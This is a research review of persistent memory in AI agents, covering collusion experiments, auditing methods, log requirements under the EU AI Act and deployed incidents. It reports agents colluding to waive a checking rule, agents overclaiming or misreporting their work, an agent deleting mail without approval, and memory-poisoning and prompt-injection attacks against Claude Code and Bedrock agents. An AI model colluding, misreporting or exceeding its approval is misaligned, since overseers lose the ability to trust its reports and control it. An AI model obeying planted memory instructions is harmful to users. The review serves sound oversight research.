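Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents with the same data charged prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, the figure fell to 7 per cent. Collusion also weakened in larger markets, though not steadily. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers and 3 per cent above it with five.

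The form of the history may also affect pricing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the raw history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Agents that received a summarised history moved towards competitive prices. But these agents also chose a spread of possible prices instead of a single one and revised it only every 25 or 50 periods, so the summary may not have caused the difference.

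Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested remedies that do not change the agents' memory. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that priced at random had the strongest effect.

### A checking rule that nobody can follow

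Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, changed the memories of agents that were already colluding. The experiment uses a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who, as Cahyono reports, saw collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. Two agents play a series of episodes, each with four steps:

1. Each agent tests a different piece of code and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents send each other two messages of at most 200 characters.
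3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each agent learns what reward it earned and why, and writes a private reflection.

The rule requires an agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log, the record of every tool call the partner made while testing. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting. The reward, however, favors accepting. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the partner's work was correct, so if partners are right nine times in ten, accepting earns 9 points on average and rejecting earns 1. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

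Each pair played for the reward until it had colluded twice, and Cahyono then saved its history. The 45 saved histories came in equal numbers from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono resumed each history many times with one thing changed, for a total of 1,325 runs including controls. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
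|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The agents therefore needed the reward to start colluding, but they could continue without it for at least the next five episodes. Pairs that had openly agreed in their messages to relax the rule were no more likely to stop than pairs that had gradually begun colluding without an open agreement.

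Cahyono also cut the histories off before the first collusive episode, so they contained mostly rejections, and introduced a rule that allowed summaries. The agents still accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't simply repeating their last action.

The effect of telling agents that the reward had ended may depend on the task. When pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of testing code, they colluded in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended without notice and in 1 of 25 when they were told it had ended. That test used only five histories.

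### Which part of the memory mattered

Cahyono then ended the reward without notice and deleted one part of both agents' memories:

| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases, at rates from 26 to 100 per cent. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the messages and, less strongly, on the reasons. A stored reason seems to have helped the model treat its earlier acceptances as a precedent. The effect of the reasons matters for structured records, which often have a field for them.

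For DeepSeek, any two of the three parts were enough for collusion. Gemini depended partly on the messages, mainly in pairs that had never openly agreed to collude. Without their messages, those pairs colluded in 11 of 50 episodes, compared with 22 of 23 for pairs with an open agreement. Cahyono suggests that the pairs with an open agreement had restated it elsewhere, for example in their reasons. If so, deleting the original agreement would leave copies behind, as happens with errors and poisoned entries.

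A smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories varied how far back the agents could remember after the reward ended. Agents with their full history colluded in 72 per cent of episodes over the next ten. Those that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24 per cent of the first five and none of the next five, and those that remembered only the last two stopped at once. The collusion persisted because the agents remembered the rewarded period; remembering later acceptances without a reward was not enough to sustain it.

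A flat file with a size limit might lose such a precedent when it drops old material, while a summary that lists every standing decision would keep it. But Cahyono's agents read their whole transcript, so the experiment didn't test either kind of memory.

### Replacing one partner

Cahyono also wiped the memory of only one agent in each pair, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. After the reward ended, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. But the remaining colluders still accepted it in 73 per cent of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna's colluders that their partner was new made no difference.

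While the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept, and many pairs colluded at least twice within five episodes:

| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was from a different model. Wiping both memories removes the precedent, but the column for new pairs shows that agents can create another one if the reward still favours collusion.

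### Why repairing the channel worked at once

Finally, Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, so that agents could send complete logs and follow the original rule, and planted a fault in one agent's work. Although no one had caught or punished the colluding agents, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

The likely explanation is that the agents' precedent was meant for cases where the log did not fit. Once the log fitted, that reason no longer applied, and reading it both satisfied the rule and earned more reward. Under the earlier penalties, the agents could still meet the rule only by rejecting everything.

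The collusion in this experiment was mild. GPT-6-Luna's colluders accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work when their partner had admitted doubts about the work and asked for a favour. When agents collude for gain, there may be no broken procedure for an operator to repair. Cahyono also tried replacing agents in Fish and colleagues' market, but the new sellers started near the highest price allowed, so the pilot could not show whether removing the sellers' memory would restore competition.

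### A history can also preserve distrust

Longer memory can make agents cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they saw more of the game's history. In one game, the small model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 21 per cent when it saw the last 80.

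Liu and colleagues then kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation in all five models tested, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. Agents may keep retaliating if they remember a betrayal, or keep taking a shortcut if they remember that it worked. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki and Arita, 2026) also found that even a short memory sharply reduced cooperation among agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

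These players broke no rule by cooperating, so the results are only indirect evidence about collusion. The results count against a general policy of shortening agents' memories to prevent collusion, since it could make legitimate teamwork either harder or easier.

### Memory formats and coordination

The nearest comparison of memory formats concerns permitted coordination. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), Talebirad, Redman and colleagues had one agent describe an object to another using three-letter codes with no agreed meaning. The second agent chose among four objects, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Both agents always saw the last 20 rounds, and most versions added a further memory. The table shows accuracy in the last 50 of 200 rounds, averaged over three runs:

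| Added memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared table that software compiled from successful rounds | 83% |
| None | 66% |
| Private free-text notebook, rewritten every round | 65% |
| Private list of ten slots, edited one at a time | 53% |
| The same list with a general note | 46% |

The slot list did worse than free text, although it is the more structured of the private memories. It had no way to retire entries, and outdated and conflicting ones piled up. The notebook's problem was that the sender sometimes gave an old code a new meaning. The shared table worked best, but it also differed from the others in that both agents could read it and neither could edit it. The ranking of the private memories is uncertain because each version had only three runs and the results varied widely between them.

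None of these experiments compares how structured and flat memory affect collusion. Fish and colleagues used flat notes, Cahyono used full transcripts, and Talebirad and colleagues measured coordination the agents were supposed to achieve. To test this directly, researchers could give new agents the same colluding pair's history in one of three forms (a flat file, typed entries with reasons, or typed entries without reasons) and count how often the agents waive the rule.

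### What a shared record passes on

Cahyono's newcomers started with an empty memory, but a new agent on a project usually reads the records its predecessors left. Suppose agents on the payment team have to check one another's refunds against complete logs that are too long to send. One of them records a way round the problem:

```
D3 | decision | 3 June | author: agent 1 | source: session 41
     Accept summaries of refund checks; full logs exceed the message limit.
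```

A newcomer learns from this entry how the team works, and it may also lead the newcomer to waive the check from its first day. The practice would then continue even if every agent were replaced, much as human groups have kept an old division of labour after members left.

Two other experiments suggest that inherited memory can have this much influence. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped memories between agents in a simulated social network. On average, the recipients' behaviour moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the donors'. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that knowledge was lost when each agent passed on only a short note based on the previous note. Most of that knowledge was recovered when an agent that could read the full record wrote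 the note. Neither experiment involved collusion, but agents given a fuller record would presumably inherit bad precedents as well as useful lessons.

A reviewer can use the same entry to see when the waiver began, which agent introduced it and why, and can then raise the message limit and retire D3. But keeping the reason is a drawback if it makes agents more willing to follow the precedent, as it seems to have done with GPT-6-Luna.

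Cahyono tested only whether memory sustains a bad precedent among agents that helped create it. No newcomer read the old record, and no independent reviewer tried to find the precedent in it. Some evidence suggests a reviewer could have found it. One Gemini agent wrote that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded". When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna's colluders whether the complete log had arrived, they truthfully answered no all 60 times, even though their partner lost points as a result. But that auditor already knew what to ask, whereas someone reviewing a long project record would first have to notice the waiver. A readable record may also contain hidden meaning.

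## Tests of whether a person can audit an agent's memory

An auditor of an agent's memory asks whether they can read an entry, trace it to its source, and tell what it caused. The table shows the answers for the flat-file line "use interface B" and for entry D2 in the invented payment case.

| Question | Flat line | Entry D2 | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I read it? | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
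| Can I trace it to its source? | No, though git may show who changed the line and when | Yes, to incident report 14 | The report itself |
| Can I tell what it caused? | No | No | A log of what each session loaded and did |

### What people know about a stored memory

Some users know too little about an assistant's memory to think of checking it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27 for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Some believed the memory lasted only as long as the chat window, and others believed their chats went into the model's training data. One wasn't sure whether a memory function existed. The participants wanted to be able to review, edit and delete entries.

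Assistants also save most entries without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries in ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. For 96 per cent of the entries, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share (95 per cent) for 7,051 memory updates. Dash, Wu and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, but users can question the other 16 per cent only if they look at the list.

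The user study in *MemoSync* comes closest to a controlled test of memory review. In it, 132 people built two web applications with the same coding agent over four sessions. A third shared a Markdown file with the agent. Another third had an automatic memory, which they could view as a summary and change by asking the agent. The rest used MemoSync, in which people approve each change to the memory, choose the entries for each turn, see citations as the agent uses them, and get an audit afterwards.

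| | Markdown file | Automatic memory | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about what the agent had stored | 76.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Match between stored content and what the person wanted | 66.2% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Average error in judging whether the agent had applied an entry (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Inspections of the memory per person | 8.7 | 7.3 | 70.3 |
| Changes to the memory per person | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25.3 |

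In a study that took about two hours, people with the Markdown file could read and edit all of it but made less than one change each on average, so being able to correct a memory evidently doesn't lead people to do it.

The score in the first row doesn't measure whether people can spot a false entry or notice a missing one. After each session, a questionnaire displayed every stored entry and asked how completely the agent remembered it. All the entries were in the memory, so a participant who blindly gave every entry the top rating would have scored 100 per cent. The third row is more useful to an auditor because it compares people's beliefs about each entry's effect with a model's assessment of the finished code. In a sample of 200 entries, that assessment matched the researchers' own labels 97.5 per cent of the time.

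MemoSync differs from the Markdown file in its structure, approval steps, citations and audits, so the study can't show how much the structure contributed. Interviews with 12 other developers suggest that prompting people to check an agent's memory matters a great deal. None maintained the memory continuously, and ten usually checked it only after something had gone wrong. In a week-long trial with nine developers, one returned from other work and found that MemoSync's audit had flagged an entry the agent had ignored, which the developer said they would otherwise have missed. But some participants wanted fewer requests for confirmation, and people who tire of such requests may approve changes without reading them.

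### Whether the source supports the entry

A source field helps an auditor only if the cited passage supports what the entry states. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested this with a method called DerivAudit on 400 memory entries that models had written from long conversations. The method has three steps:

1. It breaks an entry into everything that must be true for the whole entry to hold. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires a move, a job, and a causal link between them.
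2. It checks each part against the passages that the writing model cited.
3. It repeats the check with up to 12 more passages, which a keyword search finds in the conversation before the entry was written.

Two model assessments supplied the labels, and a further blinded review settled disagreements. People who checked a sample agreed with 96 per cent of the labels. The entries came in equal numbers from two collections of conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium:

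| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Entries whose citations were insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All entries supported by their citations | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All entries supported by the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

An auditor who rejected every entry with insufficient citations would therefore be wrong more often than right. But 17 to 21 per cent of all entries still lacked support after the wider search. The search may have missed support for a few of these.

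The unsupported entries can be hard to spot because they often combine details that are true separately. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The stored entry described her as actively building the academy with her network's support, but nothing in the conversation showed that she had started or that her network was helping with it.

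Language models were poor at catching such entries. Three models screened 391 of the entries under three checking procedures and admitted between 59 and 90 per cent of the unsupported ones. More detailed checking could also lead a model to reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao asked one model to verify four additional facts, all of them true, the share of valid entries it admitted fell from 93 to 3 per cent. Staff who rely on a model to screen the memory may therefore find that it contains false entries and lacks true ones.

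Two other studies found that agents record information as more certain or more lasting than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined suggestions that an agent made and the user never acknowledged. Of those that reached the memory, 86 to 100 per cent appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), assistants recorded a passing remark as a lasting trait in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, although only one of the five models clearly acted on the trait later.

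In the payment case, an agent might suggest switching to interface B, get no reply, and record the switch as a decision. In a typed record, the "decision" label would make this mistake look official. The auditor could catch it by opening the source and checking whether anyone agreed to the switch.

### When several entries share one source

Several memory entries can agree but still rest on a single piece of evidence. Suppose an agent reads a blog post claiming that interface A charges customers twice. It saves a summary of the post, a lesson about A, and a decision to use interface B. An auditor who finds the three entries may mistake them for three independent pieces of evidence.

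He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a typed form of provenance that would reveal the common source. Each entry has a role, a period of validity and a list of who may see it, and links lead back to everything it depends on. The roles fall into three groups:

- Grounded: an event that the system observed directly, or a report from an authenticated person.
- Derived: a calculation, an interpretation or a recorded belief, with links to what it came from.
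- Unverified: a retrieved text that nobody has checked, a hypothesis, or something the model knows only from training.

An entry that depends on unverified material can never become a grounded one, however often an agent restates it. To test whether two entries $u$ and $v$ are independent, the software follows their links back to the original sources that the organisation's policy accepts. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are these sets of sources, the entries count as independent only when

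$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \qquad R_v \neq \emptyset, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset.$$

The three payment entries all lead back to the blog post, so together they count as at most one piece of evidence. An entry that leads back only to the shop's own transaction log would be independent of them. If the team later finds that the blog post was wrong, the software can withdraw support from every entry that depended on it, except those that another complete chain of evidence still supports.

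The rule can't detect a shared origin outside the record. If the blogger and a forum user both repeated a supplier's mistaken notice, their posts would look like separate sources.

He and Yu tested their program on 24 cases they wrote by hand. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones. A rule that only checked source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. These cases show that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show that it would work with a real agent. It reads entries already in structured form and doesn't yet extract claims from ordinary text or trace a full chain of links.

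### Rerunning a search

An auditor may also want to know what an agent found when it searched its memory. A vector store's ranking by numerical closeness is hard to explain. Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026), in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, describe a memory in which every retrieval is a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A much simplified query might be:

```
SELECT date, summary
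FROM segments
WHERE concept = 'payments' AND date < '2026-05-20'
ORDER BY date;
```

A model decides what to search for, but the database runs the search without a model. The software logs the query, so an auditor can rerun it and get the same rows if the database hasn't changed. MOSS adds material continuously, so an exact rerun months later requires a saved copy of the database or a way to exclude later entries and edits.

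One scholar has used MOSS for research, teaching and administration since May 2025. By June 2026 it held 110,183 conversation segments and a catalogue of 163,494 files, had survived three major rebuilds, and had worked with models from several companies. This is good evidence that such a memory can last and move between systems. But that year of use provides no error rate or comparison with another memory, and the user wasn't an outside auditor. Models also produced most of the summaries and labels that the queries search, so an exact query can return a wrong summary.

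The logs show what the agent retrieved but not which rows affected the answer, so Lacasse and colleagues go too far when they argue that the logs always allow someone to reconstruct why the agent gave an answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influence it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, and a true one can support an action that the agent would have taken anyway. To find out whether an entry made a difference, an auditor has to remove it and have the agent plan again, as the StateWise experiment did.

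### How accurately agents report their own work

An agent often ends a session by writing a report of what it did. The user reads this report, and the next agent may start from it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent).

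A separate set contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, though the work itself was often real. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. Another created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10. The wrong total also went into STATE.md, a project file, and stayed there until the user questioned it.

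In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which they asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a collection and report how they had done it. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68 per cent). In 53 per cent of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28 per cent it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file.

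Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an auditor with little time should start with the entries marked "fixed" or "done".

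Even an accurate report can leave out what the next reader needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A language model then answered them from different parts of the record:

| What the reader saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A structured summary alone | 45.2% |
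| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

When Xu and colleagues asked the agents that had done the work, they answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The agents could supply the information on request but hadn't put it in their reports. The structured summary was less than half as long as the reports, so its lower score isn't evidence against structured summaries.

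More than half of the missing information was about events that the reports mentioned in too little detail. In a follow-up test, adding more brief mentions made no measurable difference, while adding evidence raised the score by about 19 points. The researchers knew the right answers when they chose that evidence, so a normal report would gain less. A typed record has the same weakness if the agent enters "outcome: failed" without recording what it tried and how the attempt failed.

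*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents with work left to do often omitted a required progress report or called a tool instead. If such an agent stops unexpectedly, the agent that takes over may have no account of the unfinished step.

These studies mostly tested reports to users, not notes that agents saved for their successors. Agents might write more carefully for a successor, but nobody has a good reason to assume so, and saved notes often contain the same text as the reports.

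### Checking memory against an independent log

An agent's memory is closer to testimony than the term "oversight record" suggests, because the agent under review writes it. It is good evidence of what the agent recorded and of what later agents may have read, but weaker evidence of what happened. In records management terms, it may be authentic and intact but still unreliable.

In the studies of agents' reports, researchers could count errors only because they had a separate record of the work. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with that record. In a test on 409 reports, it found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60 per cent when it could search the same record but was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, so a good checking procedure matters as well as access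 to the record.

The log is independent only if the software around the agent writes it without going through the model, and the agent cannot edit or delete it. It should contain the commands, their results, every change to the memory, and the exact memory text that each session loaded. The log can show that a test passed, but not that it was the right test, and recording a hostile web page does not make its claims true.

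An auditor who can't check everything can take a random sample of entries. If a share $f$ of the entries is false and the auditor recognises a false entry with probability $d$, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ sampled entries is approximately

$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

If 5 per cent of entries are false and an auditor has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each false one, an auditor who samples 20 entries has about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one, and an auditor who samples 50 has about a 90 per cent chance. Sampling memory entries can't reveal events that the agent never recorded, so the auditor also has to sample events from the log and look for them in the memory.

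No published study appears to have compared how long auditors take with structured and flat memory. A study could give one group of auditors a project history as structured records and another group the same history as flat files. Both versions would include planted false entries and omit some events. Half of each group would also get an independent log. The researchers would ask what the team had decided, what evidence it had used, and what effect the decisions had. They would measure time and accuracy, and also confidence, because auditors may trust a tidy record too much.

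### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

An independent log is more convincing if people can tell whether someone has changed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few reports of such protection in the 71 works they reviewed. A common method, the hash chain, uses a function $H$ that turns any text into a short code, called a hash, which changes if the text changes. The code for entry $i$ depends on the entry $e_i$ and on the previous code:

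$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

If someone alters entry 5, its code and all later codes no longer match. That person could hide the change by recalculating the chain, so an outside party needs to keep a copy of the latest code. The chain protects the log against later changes, but it doesn't stop someone from entering a false statement.

Deletion is a change too, so it breaks the chain. This is a problem when an entry contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can in many cases require an organisation to erase data about them, with exceptions such as data the organisation is legally required to keep. If the log of the double-charging incident contains a customer's name and card details, the team may have to erase them even though it wants to keep proof of the incident.

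There are several partial solutions:

- Keep the personal data outside the chain. The chain holds only a hash of the data combined with a random number, and the team deletes both the data and the number when required. Without the random number, someone could recover a phone number by trying every possible one.
- Encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key. The encrypted text stays in the log, but nobody can read it as long as no copy of the key survives and the encryption holds.
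- Leave a marker in place of the erased material. In He and Yu's model, the marker shows that an entry depended on something no longer available, so an auditor doesn't mistake the gap for a lack of evidence.
- Set a retention period in advance, and close and delete whole sections of the log when it ends.

The first two methods leave a hash or encrypted text behind, which may still count as personal data in some circumstances. All four also reduce what a later auditor can check, because the marker shows that evidence once existed but not whether it supported the entry.

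In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or giving it up. They warn that a deleted record can survive in summaries and other material derived from it. If an agent has written the customer's name into MEMORY.md, erasing it from the log leaves the name in that file. The links that help an auditor trace an error to the records derived from it would also help the team find these copies.

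### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three articles on logs for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that maintains a shop's payment code normally would not.

| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or market it under their own name | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
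| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for the same kind of period, also at least six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act therefore doesn't require permanent logs, and these articles don't prescribe a hash chain or a particular file format.

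Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates that bind organisations are those in the current consolidated text of the Act.

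An agent's own memory, whether a flat file or a structured record, would probably not satisfy Article 12. The article calls for events to be recorded automatically, but the agent chooses what to write in its memory and can leave out a failure. Even PROJECTMEM's append-only log depends on agents and developers to record events. A log that the surrounding software writes fits the requirement much better, provided it covers the relevant events and the organisation keeps it long enough. For an agent that ranks job applicants, those events would sensibly include each change to its memory and the entries it loaded before each ranking. Without them, an investigator might see that the agent rejected an applicant but not that it had loaded a false note from an earlier session.

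## Incidents and observations from deployed systems

Reports from deployed systems can reveal failures that no experiment has looked for, because they cover real inboxes, real companies and behaviour that nobody set out to study. They are weaker evidence about causes and rates. When an agent deletes someone's mail, there is no matching case of an agent doing the same work with a different memory, and nobody knows how many other agents sorted an inbox that week without trouble. Even MOOSEDev's live trial, which counts misses as well as successes, has no comparison group.

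A security company may report an attack on real users, or one its own researchers carried out to show that a product was vulnerable. Only reports of the first kind show that attackers are using a technique, but demonstrations usually show more clearly how it works.

### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

By early 2026, ordinary businesses were trying to poison the memories of AI assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts in use that were designed to plant promotional content. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

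The links usually sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a ready-made software package, whose sellers promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

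Microsoft counted only attempts. It does not say how many people clicked the links, or how often an assistant stored the instruction, read it back and acted on it. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Its count of companies is probably too low, though, because it reviewed email and so missed links that people click on websites.

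These links would also get past some defences that worked in experiments. The instruction reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so software that labels entries by origin would probably credit it to the user. Pulipaka and colleagues told assistants not to form memories from outside content, but the assistants still saved whatever users directly asked them to remember. To catch these links, the software would have to treat any text filled in by a link as untrusted until the user confirms it.

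### Planted files and malicious skills

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack found on a customer's computer. Someone had planted an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and a coding agent opened there would read it as instructions. The file contained an instruction to install a software package already known to be malicious, according to David (2026) in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

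Forever Security argues that a website can place such a file on a visitor's computer, and similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code in its own tests. But David points out that the company could not determine how the file reached this customer. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its only evidence of their use outside the laboratory is one file on one machine. The case also involves a file of standing instructions rather than notes the agent wrote for itself.

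*ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 of OpenClaw's public skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and judged 49 of them (1.9 per cent) likely to be malicious. One of the 49 poisoned the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. These figures count available skills, so they don't measure the risk to users, which depends on how many of them installed each skill.

### Two demonstrations on real products

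Researchers at Cisco showed in 2026 that an attacker could overwrite Claude Code's memory. In their demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to set up an untrusted project and approves installing its software packages. A script in one package then rewrites the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer and changes Claude Code's settings, so the effect lasts through new sessions and restarts.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret API key, Claude recommended a source file that the whole team shares and gave no warning.

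The script edited the files directly, so a more careful model could not have refused to store the false content. Typed entries would not have prevented this either if the same user account could write to them. PROJECTMEM's log, for instance, is an ordinary text file. Comparing the memory with a copy protected from the script could have revealed the change.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions a model weights most heavily. It also told Cisco that Claude Code treats the user's account, including programs that run under it, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory can spread between users and to the helper agents an agent starts. The demonstration covered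 only one user's projects and sessions.

For a 2025 demonstration, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that summarises each session and loads the summary into later ones. The summary is divided into topics, which must include the user's goals and the assistant's actions.

Researchers had an assistant read a web page with hidden instructions. The model that summarized the session added a topic called "validation goal" and put the attacker's instructions under it. The software copied every topic into memory. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker. The assistant's replies did not reveal the attack in either session.

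Dividing the summary into topics did not protect the memory, because the model could invent new topics and nothing checked where their content came from. A fixed list of topics would have excluded "validation goal", but the hostile text might have ended up under the assistant's actions instead. This supports ZoneClaw's finding that separate compartments offer little protection unless something controls what enters them.

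Unit 42 tested one assistant with one model, gave no success rate, and did not turn on Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks. Amazon replied that turning it on is an effective defence, and Unit 42 agrees that it can stop this attack. Amazon's service can also log every prompt, every response and the agent's use of its memory. An investigator with these logs could find the session in which the false topic first appeared.

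### An agent that deleted mail

Memory can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action without approval. The agent began clearing the inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to do so.

Yue's explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary lost the instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Du describes the same kind of failure in a hypothetical example of a forgotten rule about a production database.

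A remaining instruction to "be proactive" could also explain the agent's behavior. Yue had earlier deleted every such instruction found in the agent's files, but was not sure that was all of them. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* also quotes the agent's answer when Yue asked whether it remembered the rule: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer is weak evidence against compaction as the cause, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. Only the text in the agent's context before and after compaction could show whether the rule had disappeared.

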